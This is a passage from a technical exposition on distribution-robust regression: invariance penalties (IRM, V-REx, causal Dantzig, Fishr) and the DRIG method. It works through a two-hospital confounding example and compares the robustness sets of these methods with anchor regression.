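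The guarantee still holds in a nonlinear model if a fixed embedding $\phi$ maps the covariates to variables that, together with $Y$, follow linear structural equations with additive shifts. Then $Y-b^\top\phi(X)$ is again a linear combination of noise and shift, and the proof works with $\phi(X)$ in place of $X$. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025) proves this for the DRIG objective and shows that the analyst needs $\phi$ only up to an invertible affine transformation, because the linear regression on top adjusts for the difference. If the noise and shifts have elliptical distributions, such as the normal, and the average shift satisfies a further restriction, the resulting predictor has the smallest worst-case error among all square-integrable functions. Durand and colleagues cite a kernel version of anchor regression,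 which also works in a space of nonlinear features.

The strong assumption is that shifts are additive in $\phi(X)$. In the earlier example, where $Y=0.1X^3+\varepsilon_Y$, the embedding $\phi(X)=X^3$ makes $Y$ linear in $\phi(X)$. But if a hospital's shift adds $v$ to $X$, then $X^3$ changes by $3X^2v+3Xv^2+v^3$, which differs from patient to patient. The shift is therefore not additive in $\phi(X)$, and the guarantee fails.

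In practice $\phi$ is unknown. Sola and colleagues learn it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses the covariates to a few numbers and then reconstructs the covariates from them. They rely on existing theorems showing that, under certain conditions, the compressed variables can be identified up to an affine transformation. They tested the method on gene activity in human cells, predicting one gene from nine others after experimenters had perturbed genes outside the ten. The method generally had lower errors than neural networks trained by ordinary error minimisation or invariant risk minimisation, especially at large $\gamma$. They did not compare it with a linear robust method, so the gain may come from the penalty alone.

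Every nonlinear method has a more basic limitation when interventions take $X$ outside the range of its training values. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) shows that no method can then find the minimax predictor without strong assumptions about the function that links $X$ to $Y$.

For example, suppose that training doses run from 0 to 4 and that the outcome rises by one day per unit of dose. Beyond 4, it might continue to rise at that rate, or it might rise by $1 + K$ days per unit. Both possibilities produce the same training data. At a dose of 6 they differ by $2K$ days, so any prediction misses one of them by at least $K$, and $K$ can be as large as we like. No choice of $\gamma$ helps, because the penalty depends only on the training data. A linear model avoids this problem only because its values between 0 and 4 determine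 its values everywhere else.

Christiansen and colleagues address extrapolation by assuming that the function is smooth and continues linearly outside the training range, although the training data cannot confirm that it is linear there. Their method, NILE, then uses valid instruments to estimate the causal function. It protects against arbitrarily strong shifts, so it does not offer the intermediate levels of protection that make anchor regression attractive. Kook and colleagues say that a large gain in one of their nonlinear simulations arose because the true function happened to extend linearly.

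The embedding theorem of Sola and colleagues is consistent with this result because it assumes covariates with unbounded support, so in theory no shift leads outside the training range. A real dataset has a finite range. Outside it, no observations constrain the learned $\phi$, so its values depend on the network's architecture and training.

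## Penalties on risks and gradients, 2019 to 2022

While statisticians were extending anchor regression, machine-learning researchers looked for penalties that would work with any neural network. They borrowed the central idea of invariant causal prediction, but instead of testing subsets of covariates, they chose one quantity and penalised its differences between environments during training. The resulting methods penalise different quantities, so they can produce very different models from the same data.

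A variant of the sedative example shows the difference. Two hospitals share the equation $Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$. At hospital 0 the dose is $X=H+\varepsilon_X$. At hospital 1 the doctors also vary the dose at random, so that $X=\delta+H+\varepsilon_X$, where $\delta$ has mean 0 and variance 2. $H$, $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ have variance 1, and severity $H$ makes the noise in $X$ correlate with the noise in $Y$. The causal parameter is 1. The average dose is the same at both hospitals, so the penalty in anchor regression with the hospital label is always zero, and the method returns the pooled least-squares slope of $5/3$ at every $\gamma$.

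### Equal best predictors, equal risks and equal gradients

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, require the best predictor to be the same everywhere. Their method (IRM) learns a representation $\Phi$ of the covariates and a predictor $w$ on top of it:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e.$$

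This is hard to solve because every constraint contains its own minimisation. The practical version fixes $w=1$ and adds the penalty $\lambda\sum_e\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R_e(w\Phi)\|^2$, which is zero if rescaling the predictions would not reduce the error in any environment. For a linear model, the penalty is zero when $b^\top\mathbb E[X^e(Y^e-b^\top X^e)]=0$ for every $e$.

In the example, the best coefficient is 2 at hospital 0 and 1.5 at hospital 1, because random dosing makes the dose a weaker sign of severity. The two conditions are $b(4-2b)=0$ and $b(6-4b)=0$, and only $b=0$ satisfies both. With a very large penalty, IRM therefore predicts the average for everyone, whatever the dose. Its mean squared errors are 11 and 13, against 5 for the causal parameter. A moderate penalty has a weaker effect. In simulations that included hidden confounders, Arjovsky and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by validation,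 and IRM recovered the causal coefficients better than least squares or invariant causal prediction did.

Risk extrapolation equalises the errors instead. Its main version, V-REx, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced, minimises

$$\sum_e R_e(b)+\lambda\operatorname{Var}\big(\{R_e(b)\}_e\big),$$

where the variance is taken over environments. The hospitals' risks differ by $2(1-b)^2$, so they are equal only at the causal parameter. The paper proves a more general result for linear systems without hidden confounders. If the risks are equal across three different interventions on each covariate, each fixing it at a chosen value, the coefficients must be causal. For any other coefficients, equal risk is a quadratic equation in the chosen value, and a quadratic has at most two solutions.

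The third condition is older than the other two. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, require the inner product of covariates and residual,

$$\mathbb E\big[X^e(Y^e-b^\top X^e)\big],$$

to be the same in every environment. The gradient of the risk is $-2$ times this vector, so the condition is gradient invariance. In the example it says $4-2b=6-4b$, which gives $b=1$.

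At $b=1$ the inner product is 2 at both hospitals. Least squares would set it to zero, but here it only has to be equal. At the causal parameter the residual is the noise in $Y$, and its correlation with $X$ comes entirely from $H$. A shift of $X$ that is independent of this noise leaves the correlation unchanged, so the confounding cancels when we subtract one hospital from the other. With two environments, the estimator is

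$$b=\big(\mathbb E[X^1X^{1\top}]-\mathbb E[X^0X^{0\top}]\big)^{-1}\big(\mathbb E[X^1Y^1]-\mathbb E[X^0Y^0]\big).$$

Two environments can be enough for any number of covariates if the first matrix is invertible. In one simulation with three covariates, the environments had equal means and differed only in their noise variances (1 and 4), so instrumental variables would have failed. With 1,000 cases from each environment, the causal Dantzig estimated the coefficients as $-0.04$, 1.00 and 0.03, where the true values were 0, 1 and 0. The estimates become unreliable when the shifts are weak, because the method then inverts a matrix close to zero.

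### When Y or H shifts as well

The three conditions lead to coefficients that differ more from each other when hospital 1 differs in more than its dosing. The table gives the coefficients that satisfy each condition exactly. The causal parameter is 1 in every row.

| What differs, besides the dose | Same best predictor (IRM) | Same risk | Same gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
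| Variance of $\varepsilon_Y$ is 1 at hospital 0 and 3 at hospital 1 | 0 | none | 1 |
| Variance of $\varepsilon_Y$ is 3 at hospital 0 and 1 at hospital 1 | 0 | 0 or 2 | 1 |
| Variance of $H$ is 1 at hospital 0 and 2 at hospital 1 | 0 | none | 1.67 |

The equal-risk condition fails easily, because a hospital with noisier outcomes has a larger error even with the right coefficients. The gradient condition still holds when $\varepsilon_Y$ changes but not when $H$ changes, because a change in $H$ alters the correlation between the dose and the noise in $Y$.

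It would be wrong to conclude that equal gradients are always the better choice. Arjovsky and colleagues motivate IRM with a system in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1=\varepsilon_1,\qquad Y=X_1+\varepsilon_Y,\qquad X_2=Y+\varepsilon_2 .$$

The variances of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ are both 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while $\varepsilon_2$ has variance 1 in both. IRM recovers the causal coefficients $(1,0)$. The equal-risk and equal-gradient conditions both give $(0,1)$, which predicts $Y$ from its effect alone.

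Still, $(0,1)$ has an error of 1 in both environments, while the causal coefficients have errors of 10 and 20. The effect, $X_2$, predicts very well under the kind of shift in the training data, and predicts badly only if $X_2$ itself shifts. If a new environment adds $v$ to $X_2$ and is otherwise like the first, the causal coefficients predict better once $|v|$ exceeds 3. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyzes the equal-risk condition in a similar system. If only the noise in $Y$ changes, the solution is again the anti-causal predictor. If the noise in $X_2$ changes too, there is no solution.

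Shen and colleagues compare the conditions in general, for linear systems with additive shifts. They ask when the causal parameter satisfies each one.

| Must be the same in every environment | Only $X$ shifts, no confounder | Only $X$ shifts, with a confounder | $Y$ shifts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of $Y$ given its causes | yes | no | no |
| Best predictor | yes | no | no |
| Risk | yes | yes | no |
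| Gradient | yes | yes | sometimes |

"Sometimes" means that $Y$ must not cause any covariate and that the average product of the shifts in $X$ and $Y$ must be the same in every environment. A shift of $H$ generally breaks the second requirement because it moves $X$ and $Y$ together. DRIG needs only a weighted average of the gradients to match a reference environment. The table slightly understates IRM's robustness to shifts of $Y$. Its "no" applies to changes in the mean, but if there is no confounder and only the variance of the noise changes, the best predictor given the causes of $Y$ stays the same.

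Satisfying a condition is not enough to identify the causal parameter. If a covariate never shifts, other coefficient vectors may satisfy the same condition.

### Exact invariance and moderate shifts

Suppose that only the dose shifts and that the conditions identify the causal parameter. An analyst who enforces them exactly gets an error of 5 under every dose shift, however small. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, give the best coefficients when the shift's second-moment matrix is at most $M$:

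$$b=b^*+(M+\Sigma_\eta)^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta\xi}.$$

Here $\Sigma_\eta$ is the covariance of the noise in $X$, and $\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$ is the covariance between the noise in $X$ and the noise in $Y$. The second term vanishes only when there is no confounding or when the shift is unlimited. In the example, with a mean square shift of at most $q$, the best coefficient is $1+2/(2+q)$. For $q=2$, the amount by which hospital 1 already differs from hospital 0, this coefficient is 1.5 and the worst-case error is 4.

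A finite $\lambda$, like $\gamma$, gives coefficients between least squares and the causal parameter, but unlike $\gamma$ it does not specify the size of shift they protect against. A dose shift with mean square $q$ adds $q(1-b)^2$ to the error, whereas the V-REx penalty in the example is $\lambda(1-b)^4$. Protecting against shifts with $q=2$, 6 and 18 requires $\lambda=4$, 80 and 1,700, which an analyst could calculate only by already knowing the system.

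The effect of a given $\lambda$ also depends on the units. If the hospital records ventilator time in hours instead of days, the squared errors grow by a factor of $24^2$ and their variance by $24^4$, so the same $\lambda$ acts as if it were 576 times larger. The practical IRM penalty has the same problem. In anchor regression, by contrast, both terms are squared errors in the same units, and $\gamma$ is a multiple of the shifts seen in training.

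Shen and colleagues say that none of the earlier invariance methods has a guarantee for shifts of limited size. There is a partial exception. Besides V-REx, the risk extrapolation paper proposes a minimax version, which takes the worst weighted sum of the $m$ training risks. The weights sum to one, but each may be as low as $-k$:

$$(1+mk)\max_eR_e(b)-k\sum_eR_e(b).$$

At $k=0$ this is group DRO. With our two hospitals it equals $R_0(b)+2(1+k)(1-b)^2$, which is the worst-case error over dose shifts with mean square up to $2(1+k)$. In general, the negative weights can imply negative probabilities, so the worst case may not correspond to any possible hospital. The paper found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective, and used it as the main method, although this gave up the worst-case interpretation.

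### Matching gradients in neural networks

*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to the gradient with respect to all of a network's weights. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the average gradients in two environments, a positive inner product $G_1\cdot G_2$ means that a small gradient step on one environment also reduces the loss in the other. The method therefore subtracts $\lambda\,G_1\cdot G_2$ from the ordinary loss. Optimising this directly requires second derivatives, so the paper's algorithm, Fish, approximates it by taking small steps on one environment after another and then moving the original weights part of the way towards the resulting weights.

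In a small test with one stable feature and several unstable ones, ordinary training had 97% accuracy on the training data and 57% on new data. Fish had 93% on both.

Aligned gradients need not be equal, though. The inner product also grows when both gradients become larger, which means that the model is far from optimal in both environments. In our two-hospital example, once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.1, the objective has no minimum because it keeps falling as $b$ grows. Shi and colleagues normalised the inner product during training to keep the gradients from exploding.

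Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, match the spread of the gradients instead of their average. Let $g_i^e$ be the gradient for case $i$ in environment $e$, and let $s_e$ be the vector of variances of its components. Fishr adds the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e}\|s_e-\bar s\|^2,$$

where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of environments and $\bar s$ is the average of the $s_e$. To save computation, it uses only the weights of the network's last layer. The variances approximate the diagonal of the matrix of second derivatives, so matching them makes the loss curve in similar ways around the solution in each environment.

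With squared error, the gradient with respect to the intercept is $-2$ times the residual. Fishr therefore includes the equal-risk condition, as Ramé and colleagues point out, and has the same problem when some environments are noisier than others. The causal parameter can fail the rest of Fishr's condition even when only $X$ shifts. In the two-hospital example, the variance of the gradient at $b=1$ is 40 higher at hospital 1, because the gradient multiplies the residuals by the doses, which vary more there. Shen and colleagues group Fishr with methods that equalise average gradients, but Fishr imposes a different condition, so the favourable row for gradients in their table does not apply to it.

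*Moment Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 result that aligning gradients across training environments does not guarantee a small error in a new environment. In the system with $X_1$ and $X_2$, for example, the coefficients $(0,1)$ give equal gradients across the training environments but predict poorly when $X_2$ shifts.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

IRM's best-known success is on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that a model must sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape alone gives at most 75% accuracy. They also coloured the digits so that colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training scored 17.1% in the test environment and IRM scored 66.9%. V-REx later scored 68.7%.

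Theoretical results soon gave reasons for caution about IRM. For a linear model, the practical IRM penalty gives one equation per environment, so with fewer environments than covariates there are generally infinitely many solutions. The ordinary error term then favours whichever solution predicts the training data best, even if it relies on effects of $Y$. Arjovsky and colleagues' linear theorem requires more than $d-r+d/r$ environments for $d$ covariates and a representation of rank $r$, which means more than 26 hospitals when $d=48$ and $r=24$. They could not prove a nonlinear version. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) gives nonlinear cases in which IRM fails unless the test data resemble the training data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical version can miss the intended invariance even in very simple problems.

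Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz provided the most influential evidence in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built a common test suite called DomainBed and trained 45,900 networks with nine algorithms on seven image datasets. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the best published results. On PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, its accuracy on the held-out style averaged 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best earlier method.

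Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and results on Colored MNIST support this. When researchers chose the settings on data from the training environments and held out each environment in turn, average accuracy was 52.0% for ordinary training, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for V-REx. Colour predicts the label well in the training environments, so validation on data from those environments favours models that use colour. Cross-validation for anchor regression holds out whole environments for the same reason.

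DomainBed is weaker evidence about shifts like the one in the sedative example, because in most of its datasets the style of the pictures changes while the relation between picture and label probably does not. An invariance penalty may therefore have no unstable relation to remove.

Fishr was the first of these methods reported to have a consistent advantage, with higher accuracy than ordinary training on all five of DomainBed's real datasets. The advantage appears small in later tables. In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025), Fishr averages 70.8% over DomainBed's seven datasets, compared with 68.7% for ordinary training. About three quarters of that gap comes from Colored MNIST, and the average gain on the other six datasets is 0.6 points.

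IRM has fared worse. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports these average accuracies:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | IRM | Fishr |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 83.8% | 81.1% | 85.5% |
| OfficeHome | 66.6% | 58.2% | 68.6% |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2% | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| DomainNet | 41.6% | 30.6% | 41.7% |

Benchmark tables often reuse figures from older papers, so these two comparisons may not be independent.

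*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) froze the main image network so that any difference in accuracy would come from the training objective. IRM and ordinary training tied at 62.2% on PACS and were within half a point of each other on two other datasets. The paper's own method, which adapts the invariance it enforces to the data, gained 2 to 4 points. But when the researchers trained the whole network on one PACS split, the new method scored 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Ordinary training is still the sensible default for image recognition, and a new penalty should have to beat it with the whole network trained.

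## DRIG: from gradient invariance to a larger robustness set

Anchor regression scales up only the differences between the environments' means, so it doesn't use the random dosing at hospital 1 in the previous section's two-hospital example. Requiring equal gradients does use that information, but it doesn't let an analyst choose protection against moderate shifts only. Shen and colleagues designed DRIG to allow that choice while using any change in second moments. Its penalty strength corresponds to an exact robustness set.

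### A model in which all of the noise may change

DRIG assumes that the data in environment $e$ satisfy

$$\begin{pmatrix}X^e\\Y^e\end{pmatrix}=\mathbf B\begin{pmatrix}X^e\\Y^e\end{pmatrix}+\varepsilon^e ,$$

where $\mathbf B$ holds the direct effects among the observed variables and is the same everywhere. The hidden confounder no longer has its own row. Its influence goes into the noise $\varepsilon^e$, whose entries may therefore be correlated. In the sedative example, the noise in the dose is $H+\varepsilon_X$ and the noise in the ventilator time is $2H+\varepsilon_Y$. Let $\mu^e$ be the mean of the noise and $S^e=\mathbb E[\varepsilon^e\varepsilon^{e\top}]$ its matrix of second moments. For the two hospitals,

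$$S^0=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad S^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal 2 comes from severity, which affects both variables. The 4 comes from the random dosing.

With environment labels as anchors, anchor regression is the special case in which each environment adds a fixed vector to the same noise. DRIG lets the noise change in any way that keeps its second moments finite. For example, one hospital may have more varied patients than another, or its doctors may adjust the dose more closely to an unrecorded severity. The second change falls outside the theory of anchor regression because it alters a coefficient of $\mathbf B$ in that model, but in DRIG it is another noise distribution. A change in the relation between recorded variables, such as a doubled drug effect, is still outside DRIG's model.

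New data follow the same equations, with test noise $u$ in place of $\varepsilon^e$. The whole noise vector $u$ includes both a new hospital's ordinary noise and its shift, so a limit on $u$ restricts the two together.

In the narrower 2023 version of the paper, Shen and colleagues wrote the noise as a common part plus an independent disturbance for each environment. They centred all the data at the mean of one environment, so that $\mu^0=0$ and every other environment's mean is a shift from it. We keep that convention throughout. Kennerberg and Wit proposed a similar method at about the same time, but only for environments without interventions on $Y$ or the hidden variables.

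### From excess risk to gradient invariance

DRIG needs a reference environment, numbered 0, whose noise has the smallest second moments:

$$S^0\preceq S^e\quad\text{for every } e .$$

Usually this is the environment in which nobody intervened. Let $R_e(b)$ be the mean squared error of $b$ in environment $e$, and let $\omega^e$ be non-negative weights that sum to one, either equal or proportional to the number of cases. DRIG minimises

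$$\mathcal L_\gamma(b)=R_0(b)+\gamma\sum_e\omega^e\big(R_e(b)-R_0(b)\big).$$

The later version of the paper replaces $R_0(b)$ with the smallest risk among the environments, which is equivalent when the reference assumption holds. At $\gamma=0$ the solution is least squares on the reference environment, and at $\gamma=1$ it is least squares on the pooled data. Larger values extrapolate beyond the pooled risk. With two equally weighted hospitals and $\gamma=5$, for example, the objective is $2.5R_1-1.5R_0$, which lies on the line from the reference risk through the pooled risk, five times as far from the reference risk as the pooled risk is.

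In the two-hospital example, $R_1$ exceeds $R_0$ by $2(1-b)^2$, so

$$\mathcal L_\gamma(b)=(3-b)^2+(1-b)^2+1+\gamma(1-b)^2,\qquad b^\gamma=1+\frac{2}{2+\gamma}.$$

Anchor regression produced this same objective in the first sedative example, where the hospitals' average doses were $+1$ and $-1$. DRIG can therefore obtain the objective from a difference in spread, whereas anchor regression needs a difference in averages. The excess risk has the same units as the risk, so, unlike in V-REx, the choice of units does not affect the solution.

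The method's name refers to gradients although the objective contains only risks. The link is the condition for a minimum. Setting the derivative of $\mathcal L_\gamma$ to zero and rearranging gives

$$\sum_e\omega^e\nabla R_e(b^\gamma)-\nabla R_0(b^\gamma)=-\frac1\gamma\nabla R_0(b^\gamma).$$

The left side is the gap between the average gradient and the reference gradient. As $\gamma$ grows, the coefficients converge and $\nabla R_0$ stays bounded, so the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\gamma$. In the example it is 0.57 at $\gamma=5$ and 0.08 at $\gamma=50$. In the limit the two gradients are equal, which Shen and colleagues call gradient invariance.

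The penalty doesn't have to make the risks equal to achieve this. Suppose the variance of $\varepsilon_Y$ is 3 at hospital 1 and 1 at hospital 0. The excess risk of hospital 1 is then $2(1-b)^2+2$, which is positive for every $b$ because no coefficient can remove the difference of 2 in noise variance. The excess risk is still smallest at $b=1$, where its derivative is zero, and a very large $\gamma$ moves the solution there.

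With two environments, gradient invariance is the same condition that the causal Dantzig imposes. With more it is weaker, because differences between environments may cancel. Suppose that hospitals 1 and 2 each add a random term of variance 2 to the dose and another of variance 1 to the ventilator time, with a covariance of $+1$ between the two terms at hospital 1 and $-1$ at hospital 2. The inner products of dose and residual at the three hospitals are

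$$4-2b,\qquad 7-4b,\qquad 5-4b .$$

The last two differ by 2 at every $b$, so no coefficient makes all three equal. But the equally weighted average of the last two matches the reference value at $b=1$, and DRIG converges to the causal parameter.

If the environments differ too little to determine all the coefficients, many vectors satisfy gradient invariance. Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG then converges to the one with the smallest reference risk. These vectors all have the same penalty, so they differ only in the first term of the objective.

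### The objective as a worst case

The main theorem identifies the objective with a worst-case error. Write

$$K_\gamma=S^0+\gamma\sum_e\omega^e(S^e-S^0),\qquad C^\gamma_{\text{DRIG}}=\big\{u:\ \mathbb E[uu^\top]\preceq K_\gamma\big\}.$$

If $\mathbb E_u$ denotes averages over new data with noise $u$, then for every $b$

$$\mathcal L_\gamma(b)=\sup_{u\in C^\gamma_{\text{DRIG}}}\mathbb E_u\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big].$$

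The proof is shorter than the one for anchor regression. Assume that $\mathrm{Id}-\mathbf B$ is invertible and solve the model for the observed variables. The prediction error is then a linear combination of the noise terms:

$$Y^e-b^\top X^e=w^\top\varepsilon^e,\qquad w^\top=(-b^\top,\ 1)\,(\mathrm{Id}-\mathbf B)^{-1}.$$

The vector $w$ depends on $b$ and $\mathbf B$ but not on the environment. In the sedative example it is $(1-b,\ 1)^\top$. Squaring and averaging gives

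$$R_e(b)=w^\top S^e w .$$

This step does not need the noise to have mean zero, because $S^e$ already includes the squared means. The objective is a linear combination of the risks, so we can collect the matrices between the two copies of $w$:

$$\mathcal L_\gamma(b)=w^\top\Big[S^0+\gamma\sum_e\omega^e(S^e-S^0)\Big]w=w^\top K_\gamma w .$$

In the new data, the prediction error is $w^\top u$ and its mean square is $w^\top\mathbb E[uu^\top]w$. This is at most $w^\top K_\gamma w$ for every $u$ in the set, by the definition of $\preceq$. Normal noise with mean zero and covariance $K_\gamma$ attains this bound, so the worst-case mean squared error is $w^\top K_\gamma w$.

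The reference assumption enters in that last step, since the normal distribution exists only if $K_\gamma$ is a possible covariance matrix. For $\gamma\le1$ it always is, because $K_\gamma$ is then an average of second-moment matrices. For larger $\gamma$ the formula subtracts a multiple of $S^0$, and the assumption guarantees that the result is still at least $S^0$. An analyst who mistakenly took hospital 1 as the reference would get

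$$K_\gamma=\begin{pmatrix}4-\gamma&2\\2&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Above $\gamma=3.2$, no noise has second moments this small in every direction, so the set is empty. Above $\gamma=4$, the formula with hospital 1 as the fixed reference has no minimum.

The proof requires only that the weighted average of the $S^e$ be at least $S^0$, and the 2023 version assumes only this. The stronger form, with one inequality per environment, ensures that the robustness set contains environment $e$ whenever $\gamma\ge1/\omega^e$. With two equally weighted hospitals, that means $\gamma\ge2$. If the analyst weights by size and hospital 1 has only 10% of the patients, $\gamma=5$ extends the set only halfway from hospital 0 to hospital 1. A given $\gamma$ is therefore hard to interpret without the weights.

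### Least squares in a hospital that does not exist

The worst noise distribution in the proof is the same for every $b$, so minimising the worst case is the same as fitting least squares in one hypothetical environment with noise second moments $K_\gamma$. Shen and colleagues note that if the noise in the new data has exactly these second moments, DRIG gives the best linear prediction.

This also gives a simple way to compute the coefficients. Let $G^e$ be the second-moment matrix of the observed $X$ and $Y$ together in environment $e$. The hypothetical environment has

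$$G_\gamma=G^0+\gamma\sum_e\omega^e(G^e-G^0),$$

and the DRIG coefficients solve the ordinary least-squares equations with this matrix. Nobody needs to know $\mathbf B$. The reference assumption translates in the same way, because $S^0\preceq S^e$ holds exactly when $G^0\preceq G^e$, so an analyst can check it on observed data.

The minimax version of risk extrapolation also used negative weights, which could imply negative probabilities. With two environments, one of which is a valid reference, its objective is identical to DRIG's with $\gamma=2(1+k)$. Negative weights are not a problem in the linear model because squared error depends only on second moments. The worst case therefore needs only a distribution with the right second moments, and one exists whenever $K_\gamma$ is positive semidefinite, even if the reweighted mixture is not itself a distribution.

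Another difference from anchor regression concerns the cross term between shift and noise, which the anchor proof could drop only by assuming that the two are uncorrelated. DRIG has no cross term to drop, because $\mathbb E[uu^\top]$ describes the total noise. This does not mean that the set contains every kind of correlation. In the two-hospital example,

$$K_\gamma=\begin{pmatrix}2+\gamma&2\\2&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

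The training hospitals all had the same noise in $Y$, so the lower right entry can be at most 5. If a new hospital also has this noise in $Y$, the ordering $\preceq$ requires its off-diagonal entry to be exactly 2. A hospital that gives less of the drug to sicker patients has a different off-diagonal entry, so it is outside the set for every value of $\gamma$.

The identity also depends on both the structural equations and the predictor being linear. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* points out that one can minimise the DRIG objective over a more flexible class of functions, but that doing so does not extend the theorem to that class.

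### How the robustness sets compare

Each method in this table minimises the worst-case error over noise whose second moments stay below some limit. Let $\bar S=\sum_e\omega^eS^e$ be the average over the training environments.

| Method | Upper limit on $\mathbb E[uu^\top]$ |
|---|---|
| Least squares, reference environment | $S^0$ |
| Least squares, pooled data | $\bar S$ |
| Anchor regression | $\bar S+(\gamma-1)\sum_e\omega^e\mu^e\mu^{e\top}$ |
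| DRIG | $\bar S+(\gamma-1)(\bar S-S^0)$ |
| Group DRO | $S^m$, if environment $m$ has the largest second moments |
| Causal parameter | none for the noise in $X$, a fixed one for the noise in $Y$ |

The same kind of calculation gives the anchor limit, with weight $\gamma$ on each environment's mean error, $w^\top\mu^e$, and weight 1 on everything else.

Both methods start from $\bar S$ and add $\gamma-1$ times a matrix. To compare the two matrices, split the second moments into covariances and means:

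$$\bar S-S^0=\sum_e\omega^e\big(\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon^e)-\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon^0)\big)+\sum_e\omega^e\mu^e\mu^{e\top}.$$

Anchor regression multiplies only the last sum, while DRIG multiplies both sums. Kostin and colleagues also write DRIG's limit in this split form for the case where only the covariates shift.

Shen and colleagues state that the DRIG set contains the anchor set. For $\gamma\ge1$, this holds if the average covariance matrix is at least that of the reference environment, as it is when the other environments add independent disturbances to undisturbed reference noise. The reference assumption alone does not guarantee containment. Suppose the noise in the dose has variance 1 and mean 0 at hospital 0, and variance 0.5 and mean 1 at hospital 1. The second moments are 1 and 1.5, so hospital 0 is a valid reference. At $\gamma=5$ with equal weights, DRIG allows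 a mean square of 2.25 and anchor regression allows 3.25. In DRIG, the smaller variance at hospital 1 partly offsets its shifted mean, whereas anchor regression scales the mean regardless of the variance.

#### How many directions two environments can cover

The more important difference is usually the number of directions in which the set grows with $\gamma$. For anchor regression, these directions are combinations of the mean vectors $\mu^e$. Two environments have two mean vectors, so anchor regression can protect against stronger shifts in at most two dimensions, according to Shen and colleagues. If the data are centred at the reference mean, one vector is zero and only one direction remains, regardless of the number of covariates.

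For DRIG, the directions are those in which $\bar S$ exceeds $S^0$. Two environments can be enough, because one covariance matrix can differ from another in every direction at once. They are enough when $S^1-S^0$ is positive definite, meaning that every combination of the noise terms has a larger mean square in environment 1 than in environment 0.

Two hospitals give the same two drugs. If hospital 1 simply gives one unit more of each, both methods protect only against shifts that raise the two doses together. If hospital 1 also adds separate random variation to each dose, DRIG protects against any combination of changes, including more of one drug and less of the other. If hospital 1 varies only the first drug, DRIG protects only against changes in that drug's dose, and a third hospital that varies the second drug supplies the missing direction. Kostin and colleagues confirm in general that,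 for shifts in the covariates, DRIG covers no directions beyond those in which the non-reference environments shifted.

With 48 measurements and an outcome, there are 49 directions. Anchor regression needs at least 50 hospitals to cover them, while DRIG could in principle cover them with two. This would be a demanding condition, because the second hospital's noise would have to be larger than the first's in all 49 directions. Experiments in which researchers deliberately disturb many variables come closer to meeting it than routine hospital records do.

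#### When DRIG and anchor regression agree

The two objectives are identical for every $b$ and $\gamma$ if the environments differ only in their means. In that case $S^e=S^0+\mu^e\mu^{e\top}$, the covariance terms cancel, and both limits reduce to

$$S^0+\gamma\sum_e\omega^e\mu^e\mu^{e\top}.$$

The two methods agree only when both measure shifts from the reference environment. In the first sedative example, the two hospitals' average doses were $+1$ and $-1$ relative to their midpoint. Measured this way, the hospitals have the same second moments, so DRIG would find no difference between them. Centring at hospital 0 makes the other hospital's shift equal to 2, and both methods then give $1+1/(1+\gamma)$. The earlier formula, $1+2/(2+\gamma)$, came from centring at the midpoint. At $\gamma=5$, the coefficient is 1.17 with hospital 0 as the reference and 1.29 with the midpoint. Both are valid,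 but the first protects against departures from hospital 0's policy and the second against departures from the average policy.

DRIG as described needs environment labels, so it cannot use a continuous anchor such as a date. Shen and colleagues offer an extension for data that have both environment labels and a continuous anchor. It first removes from $X$ and $Y$ the part that the continuous anchor predicts within each environment, then applies the DRIG objective to the remainder. It also adds a separate penalty on the prediction error that the continuous anchor explains, so the analyst must set two penalty strengths.

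#### Group DRO and the causal parameter

If one environment $m$ has the largest second moments, its risk is the largest for every $b$, and group DRO is least squares in that environment. With two equally weighted environments, this is DRIG at $\gamma=2$. Group DRO has no parameter for increasing robustness, so it cannot be tuned for noise larger than any in training. If no environment dominates, the worst one depends on $b$, and Shen and colleagues say it is unclear which set of shifts group DRO protects against.

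At the causal parameter $b^*$, the prediction error equals the noise in $Y$, so $b^*$ remains the minimax choice when the noise in $X$ has no limit and only $\mathbb E[u_Y^2]$ is bounded. The resulting robustness set includes the hospital that gives less of the drug to sicker patients, which DRIG's set excludes.

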